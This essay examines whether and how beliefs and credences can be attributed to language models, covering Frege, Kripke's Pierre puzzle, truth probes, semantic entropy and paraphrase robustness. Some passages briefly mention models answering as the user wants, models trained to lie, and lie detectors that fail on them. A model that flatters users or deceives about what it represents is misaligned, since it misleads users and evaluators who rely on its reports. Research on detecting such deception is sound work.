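# Attributing beliefs to language models and the coarseness of sentence-level reports

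## Belief reports, propositions and language models

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, the text that should follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers who test them often write that a model knows, thinks or believes something, as people say of each other. For example, an evaluator types "Is London pretty?", the model answers "yes", and the evaluator records that the model believes that London is pretty.

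Several steps lie between that answer and that record. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token, here "yes", from that distribution. The evaluator turns the question into the statement "London is pretty" and reads the token as assent to it. The evaluator then infers belief from assent, on the principle that a speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is pretty" believes that London is pretty. Philosophers call this inference disquotation. The words after "believes" must also pick out something for the model to believe before anyone can score the belief as true or false, or compare it with the model's other answers. Any of these steps can go wrong independently. For example, a second draw might have produced "no", the model might be giving whatever answer its user seems to want,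 or "London" might refer to the city in Ontario.

### That-clauses and what they name

A sentence of the form "A believes that p" is a belief report, and "that p" is its that-clause. On the standard view, the that-clause names a proposition, which philosophers also call the content of the belief. A proposition is true or false, and one person can believe it while another doubts it and a third asserts it in a different language. The report is true if A stands in the believing relation to that proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, "hopes" and "knows" arguably work the same way, and a report can omit the that-clause, as in "Jack believes what Jill said". The view is appealing partly because the same proposition can be what Jill said, what Jack believes and what is true. An honesty evaluation compares what a model states with what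 it believes, so it needs propositions on both sides of the comparison.

The standard view leaves open how finely to distinguish propositions, and the usual test case comes from astronomy. Greek observers used "Hesperus" for a bright body in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" for one in the morning sky, but both are Venus. An observer who does not know this might accept "Hesperus is beautiful" and reject "Phosphorus is beautiful", perhaps because she has only seen Phosphorus through cloud. Do the two sentences express the same proposition?

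If a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true, "Hesperus is beautiful" and "Phosphorus is beautiful" express the same proposition. Most philosophers since Saul Kripke have held that a name still refers to the same thing when we talk about how things might have gone. On that view, no situation contains a beautiful Hesperus and a plain Phosphorus. The two sentences also express the same proposition if a proposition consists of an object and a property, because both combine the same planet with the same property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* discusses propositions of this second kind, also called Russellian after Bertrand Russell. They are a little finer than sets of situations. For example, "two is even" and "seven is prime" are both true in every situation, but they express different Russellian propositions because they concern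 different numbers. This refinement makes no difference in the case of the Greek observer.

The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument for finer-grained propositions in 1892. He held that a name has both a referent and a sense, which is a way of presenting the referent (a mode of presentation), and that propositions consist of senses. By his test, two sentences differ in sense if a competent speaker can rationally accept one while rejecting the other. The observer does this, so the sentences express different propositions. If contents were coarse, she would believe both a proposition and its negation, and would seem illogical when she is only unaware of an astronomical fact.

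Defenders of Russellian propositions have replied to this problem in different ways. Mark Crimmins and John Perry, and separately Mark Richard, hold that the truth of a belief report depends on more than which proposition the person believes. Nathan Salmon denies that the two reports about the observer differ in truth, and attributes the apparent difference to something other than their meaning. Fregeans have trouble with reports about groups. People attach different ways of thinking to a single name, so "many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics" cannot convey the way each of them thinks of Smith. The same problem arises when an evaluator asks ten models the London question and writes that eight of them believe that London is pretty.

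### Whether language models believe anything

If the model has no beliefs, the London report is false no matter how finely we distinguish the contents of beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether it has any, largely because they disagree about what belief is.

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain and predict its behaviour, and that its internal workings do not directly matter. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this standard to language models and find the evidence suggestive. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts or refuses, one early ChatGPT model tended to make higher offers after it had played the responder. Coding agents, models with access to editors and files, break a task into parts, test their work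 and revise the plan when it fails. Against this, users set the agents' goals, each session starts afresh, and slightly rewording a question can change the behaviour a good deal.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so "the model believes that London is pretty" would describe one conversation and be weak evidence about the next. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied outputs, and that what the model outputs differs from what it believes. On the second reply, the model can still have beliefs, but its answers give evaluators poor evidence of them.

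For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a belief that p is an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein find stronger evidence here, citing an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained probes, small separate programs that take the model's internal activations as input, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes erred 1.7% of the time, which is good evidence that the model represents the board. But a representation is a belief only if it guides behaviour in the right way, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether this one does.

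Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, sets the inner machinery aside again, but he counts more than behaviour as the surface. To believe something is to have a pattern of dispositions: to act in certain ways, to draw certain inferences, and to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise when the thing turns out false. A system with no experiences would be a borderline believer at best. Schwitzgebel expects no agreement on whether AI systems are conscious, and he also expects people to go on needing words for what a robot "thinks". He therefore introduces belief*, which drops the conscious part. A model believes* that P if it

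- consistently outputs P, or text of similar content, when someone asks about P;
- often outputs P when P bears on something else it is producing;
- rarely denies P, or its plain consequences, or professes ignorance of them;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to its output;
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable until evidence against P turns up.

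A single "yes" about London meets at most part of the first condition. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, all from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded in the same reply that it was cobalt. Models of that time already answered consistently about the capital of France. Newer models have since replaced them, so the example doesn't show where models now lack belief*, but it does illustrate how a model can fall short of it.

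Murray Shanahan has urged caution about describing language models in terms of belief and knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, quote his 2022 argument that a bare-bones model does not "really" know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, just as humans came to track the truth in some domains although natural selection shaped them for reproduction. This reply counters Shanahan's objection but provides no positive evidence that language models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that this is a live hypothesis.

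Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a more radical argument about the output itself in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have a literal meaning on an occasion, and that language models cannot have the right kind of intentions. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or sports equipment. A model, they argue, has only statistics about which tokens follow which, and it encodes "bat" as the same string of numbers in either use. That last point is true only of the model's initial encoding. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how later layers update each token's encoding with information from the surrounding words, so context can separate the two meanings. But an encoding that varies with context still falls short of an intention, so this correction does not defeat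 the main argument.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen resist the first premise. The words in a model's training text have histories of meaningful use, and they think that joining such a history is enough for meaning. A student who has read one false sentence about the mathematician Peano refers to Peano when she repeats it, though she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, meaningless output would not show that a model lacks beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein compare a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French, and who has plenty of beliefs whatever her sounds mean. The argument would instead undermine the evaluator's reading of "yes" as assent.

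### Conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look for belief inside the network. Economists can draw out a person's real opinions by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in the network. So Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal representation of truth must be like for the word "belief" to be useful. They give four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

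The first is accuracy. On questions the model ought to be able to answer, what a probe decodes should mostly be true, because we credit a model with beliefs to help explain its success. This limits the test to settled facts, where truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell relied on accuracy alone, and their probes scored highly on sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

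Coherence requires decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent with one another and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. The same decoding method must also work on combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model should not be confident both that it does and that it does not. Collin Burns and colleagues built a method around coherence, but it also proved fragile because too many other properties pass the test, such as being believed by most Westerners.

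Uniformity means that one way of decoding a model's beliefs works across subjects, such as the sizes of numbers and the locations of cities. It would let researchers read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers they do not know. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement that may change as the tools improve, and they report weak evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false in a model's activations sometimes differs even between positive and negative statements about cities.

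The last condition is that the model must use the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by shifting the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain, they have evidence that the representation was functioning as a belief. General tests are harder to devise because output depends on more than belief. For example, a model can use true beliefs to deceive as well as to tell the truth.

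### Degrees of confidence

Evaluators also report a model's confidence, or credence, which is its degree of belief in a proposition. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists generally mean such reports literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, the usual techniques may fail to measure them.

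They support the first claim by pointing to what the scientists want. Many scientists say they want honest models, and they worry that a model could score well by imitating a well-calibrated person, one whose predictions made with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time. This worry makes sense only if the model might have its own level of confidence, which the imitation could misrepresent.

One way to measure a model's credence is to ask it for a number, but the software picks the answer at random from several the model might have given. Another is to ask the same question many times. If 95 answers out of 100 agree, the evaluator infers a credence of about 95%. The user's settings, especially temperature, distort this estimate. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the software draws. Keeling and Street think that standard settings can remove the distortion, but they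 find no explanation of why the spread of answers should reveal a credence.

The third technique reads the probabilities directly, and it fits the London case. Suppose that after "Is London pretty?" a model gives a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.10 to "sure" and "absolutely" together, 0.20 to "no", 0.06 to "perhaps" and 0.04 to irrelevant tokens (the figures are invented). The simplest rule takes the 0.60 as the model's credence that London is pretty. But "sure" is an affirmative answer too, so a second rule adds up the affirmative tokens and gets 0.70. A third allows for the irrelevant tokens by dividing by the total for affirmations and denials:

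credence = P(affirm) / (P(affirm) + P(deny)) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) ≈ 0.78

The third rule ignores "perhaps", even though it expresses an attitude to the question just as "yes" does. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include it, since the probability of the token and the uncertainty the token expresses are on different scales. The figures also change if the evaluator asks "Is it true that London is pretty?" instead. The underlying difficulty is that the probabilities attach to tokens rather than to the propositions that credences are about.

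### Having beliefs and having particular beliefs

Whether a model has beliefs is a separate question from which beliefs it has. Suppose that a model does well on accuracy, uniformity and use, but a probe finds that it accepts "Hesperus is beautiful" and rejects "Phosphorus is beautiful". Whether the model is coherent depends on whether these sentences have the same content. Herrmann and Levinstein want the same result for sentences with the same content, and they include "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" because both express the same state of affairs. By that standard, the sentences about Venus also have the same content, so the model is incoherent. On Frege's view their contents differ, and the model is like the Greek observer, who is coherent but doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet.

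The other accounts have the same difficulty. Schwitzgebel's first condition concerns text "of similar content", and Keeling and Street object that probabilities shift between semantically equivalent prompts. Both require a way to tell when two sentences have the same content. None of the positions on whether models have beliefs provides one, and that-clauses may not either, since some philosophers divide contents more finely, by types of cognitive act. An evaluator who grants, for the sake of argument, that the model has beliefs must still decide what makes one of them the belief that London is pretty.

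## How a model's answers are turned into belief reports

An evaluator's scoring procedure determines which beliefs a model gets credit for, because it treats some answers as the same and others as different. Most procedures use sentence-matched scoring, in which the evaluator writes a sentence and credits the model with that belief if its answer matches the sentence or if a person or program judges the two equivalent. The table lists four of these procedures, along with truth probes, which use the model's internal activations instead of its answer.

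| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | Which answers count as the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The model's answer and a reference answer | Match or no match | Identical strings, often ignoring capitals and punctuation |
| Multiple choice | A question with a list of options | One option | Answers that pick the same option |
| Judge model | The question, the model's free answer and usually a reference answer | A verdict from a second model | Whatever the second model treats as equivalent |
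| Entailment grouping | Many answers to one question | Groups of answers, each with a share of the total | Answers that entail each other |
| Truth probe | The activations that a sentence produces inside the model | A number from 0 to 1 | None: each sentence gets its own number, and the evaluator compares them |

### Exact match, multiple choice and judge models

Exact match is objective and easy to apply, but it treats equivalent answers as different. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives the example of "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". Evaluators can reduce these mismatches by prescribing a format, but they then have to discard any answer that doesn't follow it or mark it wrong.

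Multiple choice avoids the problem by making the model pick from the evaluator's own sentences. However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that the options alone are often enough to find the right answer in popular benchmarks, so a correct pick may have little to do with the question. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) review earlier studies which found that the order of the options affects what models pick. The options also limit which beliefs a model can express. When an evaluator asks whether London is pretty, a model that would have written "only the parks" has to choose "yes" or "no".

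A judge model makes it possible to score free answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* recommends having the model answer without seeing any options, then having a second model decide whether the answer matches a reference. On two difficult benchmarks, this method agreed with human graders better than multiple choice did, while judges without a reference answer agreed with them poorly. Several models changed rank significantly when the judge scored their free answers.

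This is good evidence that a judge can recognise correct answers, but two correct answers can differ in meaning. *SePer* (2025), which proposes a way to estimate a model's belief in a reference answer, takes "Peter Bergmann" and "Ludwig Planck" to be equally correct answers to "Who did Einstein work with in 1933?" and would count them as the same event when calculating probabilities. Although that may be reasonable for grading an exam, a belief report has to keep the two answers apart, because someone can believe that Einstein worked with Bergmann and have no opinion about Planck. The formal definition in *SePer* does keep them apart, because it treats two texts as equivalent only if each entails the other.

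### Grouping answers that entail each other

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used the same definition in 2024 to detect answers that a model is likely to have made up. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the steps. The evaluator samples several answers to one question. A program compares each new answer with a representative of every existing group, using a language model to check whether the two entail each other. The answer joins a group if they do, and starts a new one if it matches no existing group.

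The evaluator then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups, using a quantity called semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of group k. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains, evaluators can calculate the shares from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers, or count the answers in each group. In an invented example, a model describes London ten times, calling it pretty four times, attractive three times and ugly three times. If "pretty" and "attractive" fall into one group, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy is 0.61. If they fall into separate groups, the same ten answers have an entropy of 1.09, and the share supporting "the model believes that London is pretty" drops from 70% to 40%.

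The groups agree fairly well with human judgment. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared them with a human rater's groups for answers from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. On three measures of agreement, each with a maximum of 1, grouping by entailment scored between 0.61 and 0.89, and grouping by embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.88. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) recommends grouping by embeddings rather than by entailment, and embeds each answer together with its question so that short answers keep their context. But similarity is a matter of degree, so the groups depend on the threshold chosen for putting two answers together.

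Entailment seems to be a firmer standard, but it is hard to apply consistently. If answer A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A must mean the same as C. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) lists this among the requirements for any grouping. A program that accepts an entailment whenever its confidence passes a threshold may break this rule. Comparing each answer with one representative of each group makes the groups depend on the order in which the answers arrive. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* instead links every pair that passes the test and treats each chain of links as one group, which can put A and C together even when the program finds that neither entails the other.

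Logical entailment is also too coarse for beliefs. Under the strict definition, "two is even" and "seven is prime" entail each other, as do "Hesperus is beautiful" and "Phosphorus is beautiful" if names keep their referents. A trained entailment model does not apply the strict definition and would presumably separate the two sentences about numbers. Its classification of the sentences about Venus would depend on its training examples and would not include an explanation of why the contents are the same or different. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* accepts that users may define equivalence to suit their needs. That is sensible for measuring uncertainty, but it means that entailment grouping does not determine how finely an evaluator should distinguish beliefs.

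### Truth probes and negation

A truth probe gives each sentence a number, which researchers read as the degree to which the model represents the sentence as true. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes on sentences labelled true or false, while Burns and colleagues trained theirs without labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

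For the first method, they used statements on seven subjects, about half of them true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained each probe on six subjects and tested it on the seventh, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. They did this at three late layers and kept the best of ten probes each time. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%.

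Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements about science and companies, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% on science and from 72–77% to 43–56% on companies. Random guessing would give about 50%. A probe that completely ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement whenever it was wrong about the original, so it would score about 18% on science. The actual science scores lie between 18% and 50%, which suggests that the probes were partly responding to the statement without its negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original science statements and the negated company statements to the training data, accuracy on negated science statements rose only to 53–60%.

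Burns and colleagues' method uses pairs consisting of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻. It trains a probe p to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Levinstein and Herrmann found probes that satisfied both conditions very well, but the probes' accuracy was only 50–57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible under this method. Some of the probes had learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation. A probe that gives 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every negated one satisfies both conditions perfectly, regardless of which sentences are true.

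Later researchers disagree about whether the probes or the model caused the failure on negation. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six subjects, then tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes generalized to negations on none of the six subjects for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable of the eight models. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a weak standard. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher number than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

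Haller and colleagues attribute the original probes' failure on negated statements to the probes themselves. They trained new probes on negated statements and found that these separated true from false as well as the original probes did on plain statements. This is compatible with the original failure, because a model may separate true from false differently in plain and negated statements, so that a probe trained on one kind fails on the other. More capable models seem to use the same method for both kinds, but an evaluator still needs to check this for each model before treating a probe's output as a belief.

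Even a probe that works does not settle what to report, because the model may not use what the probe finds when it answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. (Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the model's internal numbers.) Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several models gave poor answers about the same statements before post-training, which fixed this. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes separated the texts well, but the answers often ranked them in reverse, and on average post-training made the models worse at telling the texts apart in their answers.

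So an evaluator could write two conflicting reports about the same model and sentence, one based on the probe and the other on the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use a representation when it produces text counts against relying on the probe alone. But the answer is hardly better evidence if it contradicts information the model has. Probes are also unreliable with models trained to lie, and Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

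### Rewording and changes of context

To report a belief rather than a reaction to a sentence, an evaluator should get the same result when the question is reworded. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) reworded multiple-choice science questions and found that two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered fewer of them correctly. This may be partly because the models had memorised some questions from their training data, which would also be a reason to doubt belief reports based on the original wording.

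Probes can fail much more severely. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes models trained to give wrong answers and a probe that distinguished their honest and dishonest states almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The drop was similar whether the researchers replaced individual words, restructured the sentences or translated them into another language and back.

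That probe had been trained only on the original wording, which could explain its failure. Haller and colleagues ruled out this explanation by training new probes for each change to the text. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and simple factual statements, AUROC was at least 0.96 before any changes. It fell when they added typing errors and stray punctuation, inverted the word order, or translated the text. The probes generally did worse the more unusual the text was for the model, but translation lowered their performance without making the text more unusual. The decline was just as steep on questions that the model had answered correctly. Among the Llama models, probe performance declined fastest for the largest, but when the researchers asked the models directly whether statements were true, larger models were slightly more robust. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes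 are artificial and that natural paraphrases would be a better test.

The text before a question also affects the reported belief. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that earlier sentences affected the output of truth probes even when those sentences were irrelevant to the statement. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after having them debate or read. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 24.9%. After reading political texts, Grok 4's had shifted by 27.2%.

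Some of these shifts may be real changes of belief in response to arguments rather than measurement errors. Others may not concern belief at all. In the safety questions, the "belief" was whether to comply with a request or refuse it, which is not the same as accepting a claim as true. As a measure of behaviour, another model also judged what position the model's actions implied. Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour shifted by 40.0% after debate, considerably more than its stated beliefs did, so an evaluator who recorded only its statements would have missed much of the change.

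The same thing can happen inside a model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on a Gemma 3 model from Google to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. To keep the probes from simply learning which answer the situation calls for, they included training examples in which the user declares an "opposite day" and expects false answers. They then replayed conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness or claims spiritual powers. The probes still worked on general science questions, but on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences), they rated the non-factual answers as more factual.

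The reversal occurred even when other models had written the conversation, but it was much weaker when the text was clearly presented as a science-fiction story. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role cued by the conversation. If so, a probe may detect what is true according to that role, and a report that "the model believes that p" also needs to specify the conversation.

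### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

These failures make it tempting to conclude that models have no stable beliefs to report. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking whether a single number can explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They call the number a latent degree of belief, because they infer it from the answers instead of observing it directly. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

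- In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- In the social domain, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf.
- In the scientific domain, it reads about a survey experiment, and the unknown is whether the average response is higher in condition A than in condition B.

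Each case has 16 prompts. One asks for a probability as a number. Two ask the model to choose from five categories, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 ask for a decision between two options, for example whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the standard of evidence to the model. The other 12 set the standard at one of four levels, with each level expressed in three ways. For instance, one prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another tells it that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless screening. A third offers a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. At probability p, the bet is worth taking if 4p − (1 − p) > 0, which again means p is above 20%.

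Smolin and Wilder connect the latent degree of belief z, which lies between 0 and 1, to each two-way decision with a logit model:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β > 0

Here a = 1 stands for one of the two options, such as screening the patient. Each prompt has its own α and β, which apply to every case, and each case has its own z, which is the same for all prompts. Since β is positive, a higher degree of belief makes the model more likely to choose a = 1. For example, with α = 2.77 and β = 2, the model is equally likely to choose either option at z = 0.20. It recommends screening 16% of the time at z = 0.10 and 75% of the time at z = 0.30. A larger β would make the change more abrupt. For the prompt that asks for a number, the answers are assumed to vary around z itself, which puts z on the ordinary probability scale.

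They estimated the parameters on one set of cases and made predictions on another. In the new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgments to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgments. For the more capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions were much worse for less capable models, and accuracy generally rose with the models' general ability.

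The result also held for unfamiliar questions. Smolin and Wilder fitted the model after leaving out one of the three ways of setting the standard, one of the domains, or both, and then predicted what they had left out. For the most capable models, the rankings remained close to perfect, and the predictions explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. Accuracy fell far more for weaker models. These models also treated equivalent prompts differently, and often required a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in that comparison.

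For the best models, the numerical probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This partly answers Keeling and Street's concern about asking a model for its confidence. At least in these decisions, the number a model gives predicts its other answers well, whether or not it expresses a credence in the philosophical sense.

Smolin and Wilder discarded any case in which a program could not read all 16 answers. This removed none of GPT-5.6 Terra's cases but 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, so the results for some models come from a selected subset of cases. In another experiment, they had two models reason about a case several times and, after each line of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two conversations that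 start from the same information can therefore end in different degrees of belief.

The experiment gives good evidence that capable models act on stable degrees of belief in decisions of this kind. It does not show how finely to distinguish what they believe, because the experimenters fix the proposition in advance. All 16 medical prompts concern "this patient" and include the same profile, and all the Werewolf prompts about a player use the same name. The prompts differ only in what the model has to do with the information. If a model thought of the same player both by name and by something the player did, without connecting the two, the prompts would test only the first way of thinking, and a single number could still predict all the answers.

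Smolin and Wilder tested a version with two latent numbers per case, and it predicted no better. But the test was very unlikely to find a second belief about the player, because no prompt described the player in a second way. Good predictions also don't show that the number measures exactly "this patient has chronic kidney disease". An internal estimate of how unhealthy the patient looks might predict many of the same decisions. The numerical probabilities and exact thresholds make this less likely but don't rule out every alternative that rises and falls with the probability of disease.

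### What repeated questioning can correct

Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers reduces errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a model has a 70% chance of answering that London is pretty, the share of ten independent answers that say so will typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points, and the share of a hundred by about 5. Varying the wording, the order of the options and the kind of decision averages out the peculiarities of individual prompts. Starting new conversations averages over different lines of reasoning, but the result describes the model in general and may not fit any one conversation.

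Repeating a question does not correct errors that all the answers share. If a model's answers reverse what it represents, as some did in Laubrock's experiments, collecting a thousand of them will only make the false report look better supported. The same applies if every question follows the same debate, or if the model always gives the answer it predicts the user wants. Evaluators may find these errors by using a different kind of evidence, such as probe results, the model's decisions, or answers given without the earlier conversation.

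Repeating a question cannot show that an evaluator has chosen the right proposition. A hundred questions containing the name "London" show only how the model answers when the city is called by that name. Questions that refer to the city in other ways, or in other languages, would add information, but only if the evaluator keeps the answers separate. Averaging them into a single score for "the model believes that London is pretty" assumes that they all express the same belief and makes any difference between them look like noise.

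## Kripke's puzzle about belief and that-clauses

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, describes a person who knows one city by two names without realising that they refer to the same place. Such a person may answer the same question differently depending on which name the questioner uses, and Kripke uses the case to show that our ordinary way of reporting beliefs can lead to contradiction. Philosophers already knew of similar cases, such as that of Jones, who may assent to both "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was not bald" because he doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same Roman orator. Since Jones isn't illogical, most philosophers concluded that "Tully" cannot always replace "Cicero" after "believes that". Many also took this as evidence against the view, associated with John Stuart Mill, that a name contributes only its bearer to the content of a sentence.

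Kripke objects that the same trouble arises even when nobody replaces one name with another. He compares these philosophers to a mathematician who refutes a hypothesis in topology using an assumption about sets, unaware that the assumption leads to contradiction by itself. In the case of belief, the suspect assumptions are the principles everyone uses to infer people's beliefs from what they say.

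### Disquotation and translation

In its simple form, the disquotational principle is that if a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to "p" on reflection, then she believes that p. Any English sentence can replace "p" if it is unambiguous and contains no words such as "you" or "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking to whom. For example, a man who assents to "You are wonderful" does not thereby believe that whoever reads the report is wonderful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also ties the belief to the time and context of the assent, because people change their minds.

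Each qualification excludes a way of assenting to a sentence without believing what it means. A normal speaker uses the words in the standard way and combines them by the usual grammar. For "London is pretty", she must meet the ordinary criteria for using "London" as a name of London, but she need not be able to give a description that fits only London. Many people who can say only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist still refer to him by name. "On reflection" excludes slips and momentary confusion, and "sincerely" excludes lying, acting and irony. Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke’s Puzzle about Belief*, adds that the circumstances must be normal, since a speaker under hypnosis might signal assent when she means to dissent.

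Unlike the simple form, the strengthened form also covers people who fail to assent. Under the strengthened form, a normal speaker who is not reticent believes that p if and only if she would sincerely assent to "p" on reflection. A reticent speaker may not admit what she believes, for example because she is shy, secretive or unwilling to offend. If a speaker is not reticent, her failure to assent on reflection shows that she lacks the belief. The simple form is often enough to show this too. Someone who assents to "London is not pretty" presumably does not also believe that London is pretty, as long as she is logical enough to avoid plainly contradictory beliefs on reflection.

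Reporting a French speaker's beliefs in English also requires the principle of translation, which says that a true sentence remains true when translated into another language. The principle covers only translations that preserve meaning, and Kripke allows that translators may have other aims. For example, a French history book may quote Patrick Henry's "Give me liberty or give me death!" in French, although he said it in English, because readers care more about what he meant than about his exact words.

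### Pierre's two opinions of London

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a distant city called "Londres", comes to think it is attractive, and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and rarely leaves it. His neighbours speak no French, so he picks up English by talking to them, without translating between the two languages. He learns to call the city "London" and assents to "London is not pretty". He still says "Londres est jolie" and assumes that Londres is somewhere else.

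Kripke's principles lead from this story to the following conclusions:

1. Pierre is a normal speaker of French who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By the French version of disquotation, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By the principle of translation, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is also true. So Pierre believes that London is pretty.
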